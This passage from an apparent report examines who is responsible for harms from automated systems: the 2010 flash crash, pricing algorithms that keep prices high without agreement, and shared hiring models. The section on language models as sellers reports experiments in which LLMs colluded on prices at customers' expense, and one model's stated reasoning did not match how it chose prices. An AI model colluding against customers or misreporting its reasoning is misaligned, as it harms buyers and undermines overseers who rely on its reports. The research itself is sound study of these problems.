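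This is good evidence against the idea that a fast trader's system malfunctioned, but it does not show how much the fast traders contributed to the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions, because holdings and prices affect each other. The official account relied in part on an early version of their work, so their work does not independently confirm it. They had records only of completed trades, so their data would not show a huge order that was cancelled before anyone could accept it.

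### The search for an author

The official account did not name the company that sold the 75,000 contracts. Officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Overland Park, Kansas, according to a New York Times article quoted by the blog Can Turtles Fly in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital had supplied the widely used selling algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. The firm repeated its statement from May that it sold because it was worried about the European crisis spreading to the United States. That does not explain why it sold so fast. Officials could only suggest that it was already late in the trading day, and they would not say whether they were investigating the firm.

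The case against Waddell & Reed is that it set a program to sell without regard to price, although it knew from experience how to sell more carefully. The two staffs similarly concluded that a large automated order can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price.

Others have questioned how aggressive the sale was. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted orders priced to trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders waited for buyers and half took whatever price was available. Menkveld and Yueshen also explain the crash differently. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets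 broke down, so that the seller had to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone, which they note can be extremely costly for the seller.

The second suspect emerged almost five years later, in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao with manipulating the market by "spoofing". Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel. Other traders can see the waiting orders, and a large quantity for sale suggests that the price is about to fall. If they lower their own prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply, cancel his orders and sell after the price recovers.

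The CFTC alleged that Sarao had adapted an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once. His program moved the orders whenever the price moved, to keep them at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. On 6 May the program ran for more than two hours before the plunge and put nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the price. The CFTC claimed only that his conduct contributed to an imbalance in the waiting orders, which contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

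Sarao, who had been indicted on 22 counts, pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted to placing thousands of fake orders over about five years and making at least $12.8 million from them. The summary does not mention the flash crash. Fortune (2016) reported that the CFTC also sought more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban.

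In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Navinder Sarao to a year of home detention. He had spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked her not to send him back to prison, because he had helped them with other cases. She told him that his actions "contributed to abusing the integrity of the market", according to the Los Angeles Times in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

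Several economists doubt that Sarao had much to do with the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) say it is "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. According to UC Santa Cruz, Aldrich accepted that the spoofing allegations were "100 percent correct", but he and his co-authors thought the crash could have happened without Sarao. They suggested that delays in the data feeds, which reported some trades up to 90 seconds late, may have played a significant part.

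Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, used the government's own evidence to dispute its case against Sarao. The government's expert had estimated that Sarao's orders had very small effects on the price, as the Center for Financial Stability recounts in *“Streetwise Professor” Craig Pirrong Provides Further Analysis on the Nav Sarao Charges*. The government also said that the price rebounded when Sarao turned his program off by about as much as it had fallen when he turned it on, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall. Sarao logged off at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the plunge, according to a passage by the journalist Liam Vaughan that Slashdot quotes in *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?*. If his orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have let it rise.

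An average effect on ordinary days may be a poor guide to what happens in a market that is short of buyers. Sarao's two hours of apparent selling might have discouraged people who would otherwise have left offers to buy, and those offers would not necessarily have reappeared when he logged off. The CFTC says he used the program on more than 400 trading days, nearly all of which passed without a crash, so his spoofing was not enough to cause one by itself. It could still have made the difference on 6 May. But the evidence for that is weak, and his nearly $200 million in orders was small beside the $4.1 billion that Waddell & Reed set out to sell.

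There is still no agreed explanation for the crash. In an INSEAD Knowledge article about the arbitrage study, one of the study's researchers wrote that "we still don't understand the true cause".

### Trading halts and price bands

The Chicago exchange stopped the fall in the E-mini without knowing who was selling or why. Some traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's safeguard detects that such a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, about half a per cent of its value, it suspends trading for five seconds. Traders can still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order can execute. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

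A pause like this interrupts the feedback loop because fast traders can't pass contracts to one another, so a selling program has no new volume to follow. Buyers also get a few seconds to notice that the price is low. The E-mini's price began to recover almost immediately afterward, which suggests that the pause helped. But this is only one event, and the low price might have attracted buyers a few seconds later anyway.

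When trading firms paused their own trading that afternoon to protect themselves, they left fewer buyers for everybody else. Sales continued, at prices that eventually reached a penny. The exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could sell into an empty market while it lasted. A safeguard that makes sense for one firm can therefore make a crash worse unless the others stop at the same time.

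After the crash, the SEC extended automatic trading pauses to all the shares in the S&P 500. Regulators later added "limit up/limit down" price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. With a suitable band, a stub quote of a penny can't execute even if it is the only quote left. Weisberger (2015), in *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo*, regarded the bands as protection against a repeat and blamed part of the damage in 2010 on poor coordination between the older safeguards. This was his opinion as someone who worked in the trading industry, not the result of a test.

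Ananth Madhavan was less confident in a 2012 study published by the CFA Institute. He found that the division of trading among many competing venues helped to explain extreme price movements, and concluded that the reforms should reduce such disruptions but that another flash crash could still occur with a different trigger. Sudden price swings hit the market for US government bonds in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016, which shows that flash crashes can occur without Waddell & Reed or the particular conditions of 6 May. The bands for shares covered neither market, so these events show that a halt protects only the market that has one, not that the bands failed.

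### Whether the crash had an author

Nobody has emerged as primarily accountable for the crash. Waddell & Reed's choice looks careless, but the firm used a widely available product for an ordinary purpose, and its sale did so much damage only because of how other firms' systems responded. The fast traders were trading as they did every day. Of these parties, only Sarao had to answer to a court, for fraud and spoofing over several years. Like the prankster with the navigation apps, he did something wrong but may have made little difference to the outcome. The crash fits Critch and Russell's Type 1 because the trading systems came from many companies with no common management.

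There is no evidence that anyone intended the crash either. Sarao wanted small, brief dips that he could profit from. Waddell & Reed had every reason to want a good price for its contracts, but its program kept selling them as the price collapsed.

The single-change test gives less support to the idea that the crash had no author. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 E-minis, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales would have been roughly 45,000, fewer than the number bought. This subtraction is too simple, because some of the buyers came only after the price had fallen. Still, the firm would probably have prevented this crash if it had set a minimum price or spread the sale over five hours. In that case, the crash was not structural by Shah and colleagues'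 single-change definition, even though Critch and Russell use it as their example of diffuse responsibility.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe would apply the test to the risk of a crash that morning, which changes the result. Many firms could use algorithms that ignored prices, and the fast traders could hold only a few thousand contracts between them. Greater care by Waddell & Reed would have removed one trigger but left these weaknesses in place, and another large order in a nervous market might have had the same effect.

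The crash also happened too fast to meet Shah and colleagues' slow-cause definition, which requires plenty of time to respond. Waddell & Reed's program ran for 13 minutes before the halt, and the steepest part of the fall took about 15 seconds. No regulator could have worked out what was happening and intervened in that time. The crash fits the definition only if "cause" means the gradual automation of trading, which took years. The Chicago exchange had time to prepare for that, and its halt mechanism was already in place when the selling began.

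## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Programs that set shop prices may do harm that is much harder to notice than the visible damage trading programs did within minutes on 6 May 2010. If two competing sellers' programs settle on high prices, customers overpay every day, while both sellers' accounts look healthy and neither seller has any reason to complain.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

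Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners agree to charge more, they have formed a cartel, which is a crime in the United States. If each owner instead reads the other's sign every morning and decides not to start a price war, drivers may pay just as much, but the owners have probably broken no law. Economists call the second case tacit collusion.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law, applies to contracts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor must prove that at least two parties agreed on something. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is therefore generally lawful, as are high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate.

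This rule has practical advantages. A meeting or an email is much easier to prove than tacit collusion, because high prices may come from high costs or strong demand, and investigators can't read a pricing rule that an owner keeps in his head. A court can also order rivals to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices posted across the road. And if people rarely manage to collude without talking, as economists have tended to believe, a law that doesn't cover tacit collusion misses few cases.

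Using software is no defense for sellers who agreed on prices. In the American case against Topkins, a poster seller, sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement, so the code was a tool of an ordinary cartel. The law is harder to apply when each seller buys a program, tells it to make money and never contacts the other. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, conclude that a seller who independently adopts pricing software would not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions, even if the programs then learned to collude.

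### A worked example with two kiosks

Suppose two coffee kiosks stand at opposite ends of a railway platform. Each coffee costs £1 to make, and each kiosk can charge £2 or £2.50. Commuters buy 200 coffees a day in total at either price. If the kiosks charge the same, each sells 100. If they charge different prices, the cheaper one sells 180 and the more expensive one sells 20. The table shows a kiosk's daily profit.

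| | Rival charges £2.50 | Rival charges £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiosk charges £2.50 | £150 | £30 |
| Kiosk charges £2 | £180 | £100 |

On any single day, a kiosk earns more by charging £2, whatever its rival does. If both charge £2, each earns £100, the competitive result. Someone who owned both kiosks would charge £2.50 and earn £150 at each, the monopoly result.

Economists can measure where a pair of sellers falls between these results with the profit gain:

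profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If the kiosks average £142.50 a day each, their profit gain is 42.50 ÷ 50, or 0.85.

High prices can last if undercutting today lowers profits tomorrow. Suppose each kiosk charges £2.50 if both charged the same price yesterday, and £2 otherwise. A kiosk that undercuts its rival earns an extra £30 that day. The next day both charge £2, which costs it £50, and the day after that both return to £2.50. If the kiosk values tomorrow's money at 95 per cent of today's, it gives up £47.50 to gain £30, so the punishment of a one-day price war makes undercutting unprofitable. A kiosk that valued tomorrow's money at only 35 per cent would count the punishment as a loss of £17.50, and would undercut.

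### How the programs learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would learn rules like this on their own. They simulated a market in which two firms with equal costs sold similar products. In each period, the firms simultaneously chose from 15 prices. These ranged from a little below the competitive level, which was about 47 per cent above cost, to a little above the monopoly level, where the margin was about twice as large. Customers could also buy from neither firm. The programs received the two prices from the previous period but had no information about costs, customers or each other, and could not communicate.

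Each program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last period's two prices and a price it might charge now. The entry estimates the total profit that will follow from that price, counting later profits at a discount. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

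The learning rate, α, determines how much weight new evidence gets, and was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor, δ, was 0.95.

In the kiosk example, charging £2.50 forever is worth £3,000 at this discount. Suppose one kiosk's program overestimates the value of undercutting at £3,100. It undercuts and earns £180. The best it can then expect is £100 the next day and a return to £2.50 afterwards, which is worth £2,950 in total. This trial implies that undercutting is worth 180 + 0.95 × 2,950 = £2,982.50, so the program lowers its estimate from £3,100 to about £3,082. If the rival keeps reacting in the same way, twelve such trials bring the estimate below £3,000, and the program stops undercutting, although nothing in it refers to a cartel or a punishment.

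The kiosks would need a table of only 8 entries, but the simulated firms needed 3,375. The programs filled them in by first choosing prices entirely at random, then gradually shifting to the prices with the best estimates. In the main experiment, random choices alone updated each entry about 20 times on average.

### What the programs did

Calvano and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times, and usually stopped a run once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods in a row. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random experimentation. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across all of them, and about 85 per cent in the main experiment. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

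More competitors made collusion harder but did not prevent it. The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Random changes in demand reduced the profit gain to between 70 and 80 per cent, and a firm that entered and left the market at random pushed it below 60 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues tested directly whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting, since high prices alone do not show this. After the programs had settled down, they forced one to cut its price for a single period and watched the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, whatever the size of the original cut. The two then raised their prices gradually, and usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of price cuts were unprofitable, and the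 program that made the cut typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

Two further tests support this interpretation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish rivals, set nearly competitive prices. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that programs gave little weight to future losses, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that gain could be due to the limited list of prices, which did not include the exact competitive one.

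### Objections to the experiment

With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to finish learning, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before then, and that firms could train programs in a simulation before using them.

Training pricing programs in advance does less to keep prices high than one might expect. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The high prices therefore depended mostly on what the two programs had learned about each other. An inspector who tested one of them against an unfamiliar opponent might see little wrong at first.

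Other researchers have found that the results depend on how the programs are designed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews experiments in which collusion depended on details of the Q-learning algorithm, disappeared when the programs experimented enough, or broke down when they moved from the training environment to the market. It also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of settings and found that high prices did not depend on a particular one. This partly answers the concern about design, but all of the combinations belong to one family of programs in one kind of market.

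A third objection is that the programs may charge high prices because they have failed to learn something better. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs that had no memory, and so could not punish a rival, restricted output even more than programs that could, which suggests a mistake rather than a strategy. If so, any firm with a better program could undercut them and take their customers. Calvano and colleagues tested this by calculating the most profitable response to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both programs were making that response, and on average the programs fell short of the best possible result by only 0.2 per cent.

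In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices and the pattern of price war and recovery, then tested the finished strategies with learning switched off. They conclude that the pattern does not show how the high prices are maintained, and that the programs do not undercut each other because they never try it, even though it would be profitable. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation by Calvano and colleagues, because a program already making its most profitable response could not gain by cutting its price.

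### High prices without punishment

The dispute matters for the law because the economist Joseph Harrington has proposed defining collusion as the use of pricing programs that reward high prices and punish low ones. *Learning to Charge More* shows mathematically that firms using Q-learning can get stuck at high prices without communicating or sharing data, and that tests for punishment can miss this.

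Simpler programs can also keep prices high by misestimating how price affects sales. Suppose both kiosks test prices of £2 and £2.50 and happen to switch between them on the same days. Each sells 100 coffees at either price, so its program estimates that price has no effect on sales, and both kiosks then charge £2.50. But a kiosk that raised its price alone would have sold only 20. The error arises because each program leaves out the other kiosk's price, which changed at the same time.

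*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand from past sales and then choose the price that looks most profitable. It finds that these programs can systematically reach high prices without learning to threaten rivals, and that the firms' programs need not run in exact synchrony for this to happen. Such programs may be a greater concern than Q-learning because estimating demand first is an obvious way for a seller to set prices.

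Prices can stay high without both sellers making a mistake. Over a long period, a "no-regret" algorithm earns almost as much as the best fixed price would have. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result in which one firm uses any algorithm of this kind and the other maximises its own revenue. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, although neither firm punishes the other or even responds to its actions. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that many economists regard threats as a requirement for collusion, so by their definition this would not be collusion.

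Fast price changes may also be enough to keep prices high. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, simple programs that react to rivals' prices can raise the general price level even when every firm is competing. Such reactions can also produce prices that profit nobody. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million.

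### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany. Stations there have to report their prices publicly, which gives researchers detailed records and lets pricing programs track their rivals' prices closely. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to the stations in 2017.

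There is no published list of the stations that bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

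Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading. A station might buy the software because a new housing estate had brought it more customers, and those customers could have raised its margin anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters, such as subsidising the software at all its stations. That decision should depend little on conditions around any one station, so it helps separate the software's effect from the effect of local conditions.

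Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report in their summary of the version accepted for publication that adoption raised margins (the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel) by roughly 15 per cent. The effect was much stronger for stations with nearby competitors than for those without, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not just help stations understand their customers.

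In markets with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted pricing algorithms than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some stations adopted them. A 40 per cent increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11 cents. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, the increases were 28 per cent in two-station markets and 9 per cent for stations with competitors generally, and Hammond and colleagues still use those figures.

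Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it could also be ordinary price matching. Clark and Ershov call the behaviour only "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

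The study cannot show whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted a program from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations all sent their data to one supplier, the high margins might result from that shared supplier more than from independent programs learning not to compete on price. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

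### Language models as sellers

Training time is less of an obstacle for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, than for Q-learning, because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices in simulated markets. The models soon reached high prices without being told to collude, and small differences in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. They seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Similar results appeared in simulated auctions.

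This sensitivity to wording creates a new problem for regulators. A shopkeeper who tells a model to think about long-term profit, which is standard business advice, might get higher prices than a neighbour who words the instruction differently. Neither would have reason to see the instruction as an invitation to collude.

Firms and regulators can read the reasoning a language model writes before it chooses a price, but Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that this is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion on its own. They tested nine models in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but its account of how it chose its prices did not match how it actually chose them. The model that described its price choices most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level.

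Language models may divide a market as well as raise its prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models each sold several goods and came to specialise in different ones without communicating. Human cartels often divide markets too, because a seller with no competitor for its product does not need to watch anyone else's price.

It is less clear how far these experiments apply outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pit identical or nearly identical programs against each other, whereas real competitors use different models, private instructions and different information. Similar programs may coordinate more easily. But if most shops in a town come to buy their pricing software from the same two or three AI companies, the assumption of identical competitors will become more realistic.

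### RealPage and the shared vendor

Unlike firms whose programs learn separately, American landlords who used software from RealPage, a Texas company, gave it private information about their apartments, and the software recommended rents to them. Competition lawyers call this kind of arrangement "hub-and-spoke", with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the landlords spoke to one another if each knowingly joined a common scheme through the vendor.

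A shared vendor can also align its clients' prices without passing confidential information between them. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) notes that firms using the same algorithm make perfectly correlated predictions. A landlord that knows its rivals use the same program has less reason to fear being undercut.

Tenants began suing in late 2022, and their class actions eventually covered RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026.

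The U.S. Department of Justice and several states brought a separate case in North Carolina. A judge approved the department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage agreed to stop using confidential information from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The company did not have to admit wrongdoing. A group that favours tougher enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, Perlman (2026) wrote in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*.

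North Carolina's attorney general was still pursuing the state's own case in May 2026. He alleged that landlords had used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. The District of Columbia later reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). Because so many defendants settled, courts have had fewer chances to decide when using a shared pricing program amounts to an agreement.

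Some states have tried to answer that question with legislation. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the prices the method recommends. A law New York passed in 2025 targets landlords who set rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several owners, and the companies that supply such software.

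Both laws focus on what competitors share. They fit RealPage well, but would probably not cover two kiosks that each ran their own program, learning only from their own sales and the prices on each other's signs. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators instead test programs in simulated markets and prohibit pricing rules that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because investigators can demand a program and run it, which they can't do with a shopkeeper's thoughts. The tests would have to include the programs' usual competitors, because the profit gain collapsed quickly when Calvano and colleagues introduced new ones. They would also miss high prices caused by wrong estimates of demand.

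### Whether high prices have an author

In the RealPage cases, authorities could name RealPage as primarily accountable because it collected the data, ran the software and dealt with all the landlords. This made it an obvious party to sue and gave it the power to change the practice. The landlords who followed its recommendations share the responsibility, but a court did not need to work out how much each had contributed before it could order RealPage to stop using their data.

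Nobody is in that position when programs learn separately. Each of the two kiosk owners is responsible for the price on her own sign, but charging £2.50 for a coffee is not wrong in itself, and both owners must charge it for the price to stay there. The harm fits Critch and Russell's Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, at least until a legislature gives each seller a duty to check what its program has learned. The German stations could belong with either the kiosks or RealPage, depending on how many of them shared a supplier.

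The evidence on intention is also stronger for RealPage, but incomplete. When asked about the software's part in a 14.5 per cent rise in Nashville rents, a RealPage executive replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly" (Sethi 2026, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*). That suggests he knew about the effect, and a company that keeps selling a product it knows is raising rents has at least accepted the result. Neither his remark nor the company's settlement with the Department of Justice proves that it set out to suppress competition.

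A seller whose program learns by itself may know much less. At first, the kiosk owner wants only a good profit. If she later notices that her rival never undercuts her and that her margins are suspiciously high, but leaves the program running anyway, she begins to resemble the RealPage executive. The Q-learning program has a table of expected profits and no representation of customers' losses, so it is hard to argue that it intended those losses. Lee and Park's most collusive language model is a harder case, because it correctly reported an intention to cooperate with its competitor at customers' expense.

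One landlord leaving RealPage might have made little difference to rents across a city, but RealPage could have changed its recommendations to every client at once. The harm was therefore not structural by Shah and colleagues' single-change definition, if the software caused it. Many of the harms that involved no shared vendor are not structural by this definition either. In the German markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, so either station could probably have prevented the increase by not buying it. Either kiosk could end the high price of coffee by charging £2 every day, because its rival would then earn £100 by matching the price and only £30 by refusing.

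Neither seller has any reason to hold down its price, however. In the jammed country lane, a company that held back its drivers would have achieved nothing, whereas a kiosk that held down its price would save commuters £100 a day, and it and its rival would each lose £50. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's attention to incentives explains more here than the single-change test does. A regulator who persuaded one kiosk owner to be generous would lower the price on one platform, but the same programs would keep running at every other station.

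## Many employers rejecting the same applicants through shared models

If employers all use one model to screen job applicants, it may reject the same people everywhere, as the three letting agents' scoring model did. This harm can occur without any interaction between the employers, whereas the kiosks' pricing programs kept coffee expensive only because each responded to the other.

Suppose the same 100 people apply to ten employers in a city, and each employer interviews 30 of them and rejects the other 70. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 per cent, so roughly three people get no interview. If all ten use the same model with the same criteria, 70 people get no interview and the other 30 get ten each.

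The ten employers hold 300 interviews in both cases. Each can defend its own decisions, because it had 30 interview places to fill and used a tool that may well be better than a tired manager reading a hundred CVs. The harm comes from the overlap between their ten lists of rejections.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many separate decision-makers use the same or similar models. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field when they all grow the same crop. Outcome homogenisation occurs when the same people receive the same bad outcome from many separate decision-makers. Monoculture is one possible cause, and a prejudice shared by ten managers is another.

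### Measuring homogenisation

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure homogenisation by comparing the observed rate of failure everywhere with the rate that chance would produce:

homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' failure rates

"Failure" can mean a misclassification or simply a rejection. A score of 1 means people fail everywhere as often as they would if the decisions were independent. The ten employers who share a model score 0.7 ÷ 0.028, or about 25.

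Dividing by the chance rate stops inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous just because they fail many people. It also means the score doesn't measure the amount of harm. The letting agents' shared model wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten, which gives a score of 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100. That is four times the employers' score, although the letting agents exclude a much smaller share of people.

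Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. They first trained groups of simple models on public data, including records of German loans and a US Census survey. Each model in a group predicted something different, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each model learned from different people in the same population.

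Sharing records generally made outcomes more homogeneous but barely changed error rates, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. In a few comparisons, however, the models with separate records produced more homogeneous outcomes. Homogeneity scores were also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where they stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have found little wrong.

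Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects in experiments by Bommasani and colleagues. They trained some models from scratch to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, and adapted others from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text. They expected the adapted models to fail the same people more often than the models trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch may have learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's far larger training set kept the adapted models from learning. In tests on written text, the results mostly matched their prediction, and the adaptation method that left the foundation model unchanged produced the most homogeneous outcomes.

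In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used an audit of commercial products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others that recognise spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. They compared three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same example more often than expected by chance. The table shows three of the datasets, with homogenisation scores calculated from the published error rates.

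| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| Facial emotions (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

Some of the overlap must arise because certain examples, such as a mumbled command, are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found that all three systems failed more often on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but the systems also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed about. Difficulty alone could explain the overall pattern only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components were responsible, because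 the companies disclose so little about how they built the systems.

Improving the systems did little to reduce failures on examples that all of them got wrong. When a system improved from one year to the next, about 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected were on examples that both competitors also got wrong, but only 10 per cent of its improvement came from these. Amazon's upgrade on the WAIMAI data corrected 78 such failures and introduced 78 new ones. A company has little reason to reduce these shared failures, since it usually can't see its competitors' errors, and Toups and colleagues point out that no single decision-maker is responsible for failures across all of them.

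These tests are only indirect evidence about hiring, because identifying a spoken digit has a right answer, while sensible employers may disagree about which applicant is best.

### A better algorithm that leaves every employer worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers, too, can all be worse off using a shared algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their managers.

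In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Any given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a common algorithm. The evaluators' errors are independent, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and candidates always accept.

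For example, suppose two clinics each need a receptionist and have the same three applicants. One applicant would be worth £10,000 a year more to either clinic than the other two, who are equally good. A clinic's own manager ranks the best applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. The table shows how much a clinic gains from her on average.

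| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic uses its manager | £4,400 | £4,050 |
| Clinic uses the algorithm | £5,050 | £4,250 |

A clinic gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both choose it, each averages £4,250, less than the £4,400 each would average if both relied on their managers.

This happens because the clinics that share an algorithm both miss the outstanding applicant whenever it ranks her last, which is 15 per cent of the time. If they use managers instead, the clinic that hires first misses her 40 per cent of the time. The other clinic's manager then makes a fresh judgement and misses her 30 per cent of the time, so both clinics miss her just 12 per cent of the time.

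Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top-ranked candidate in each must be better on average than the second-ranked one. And the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

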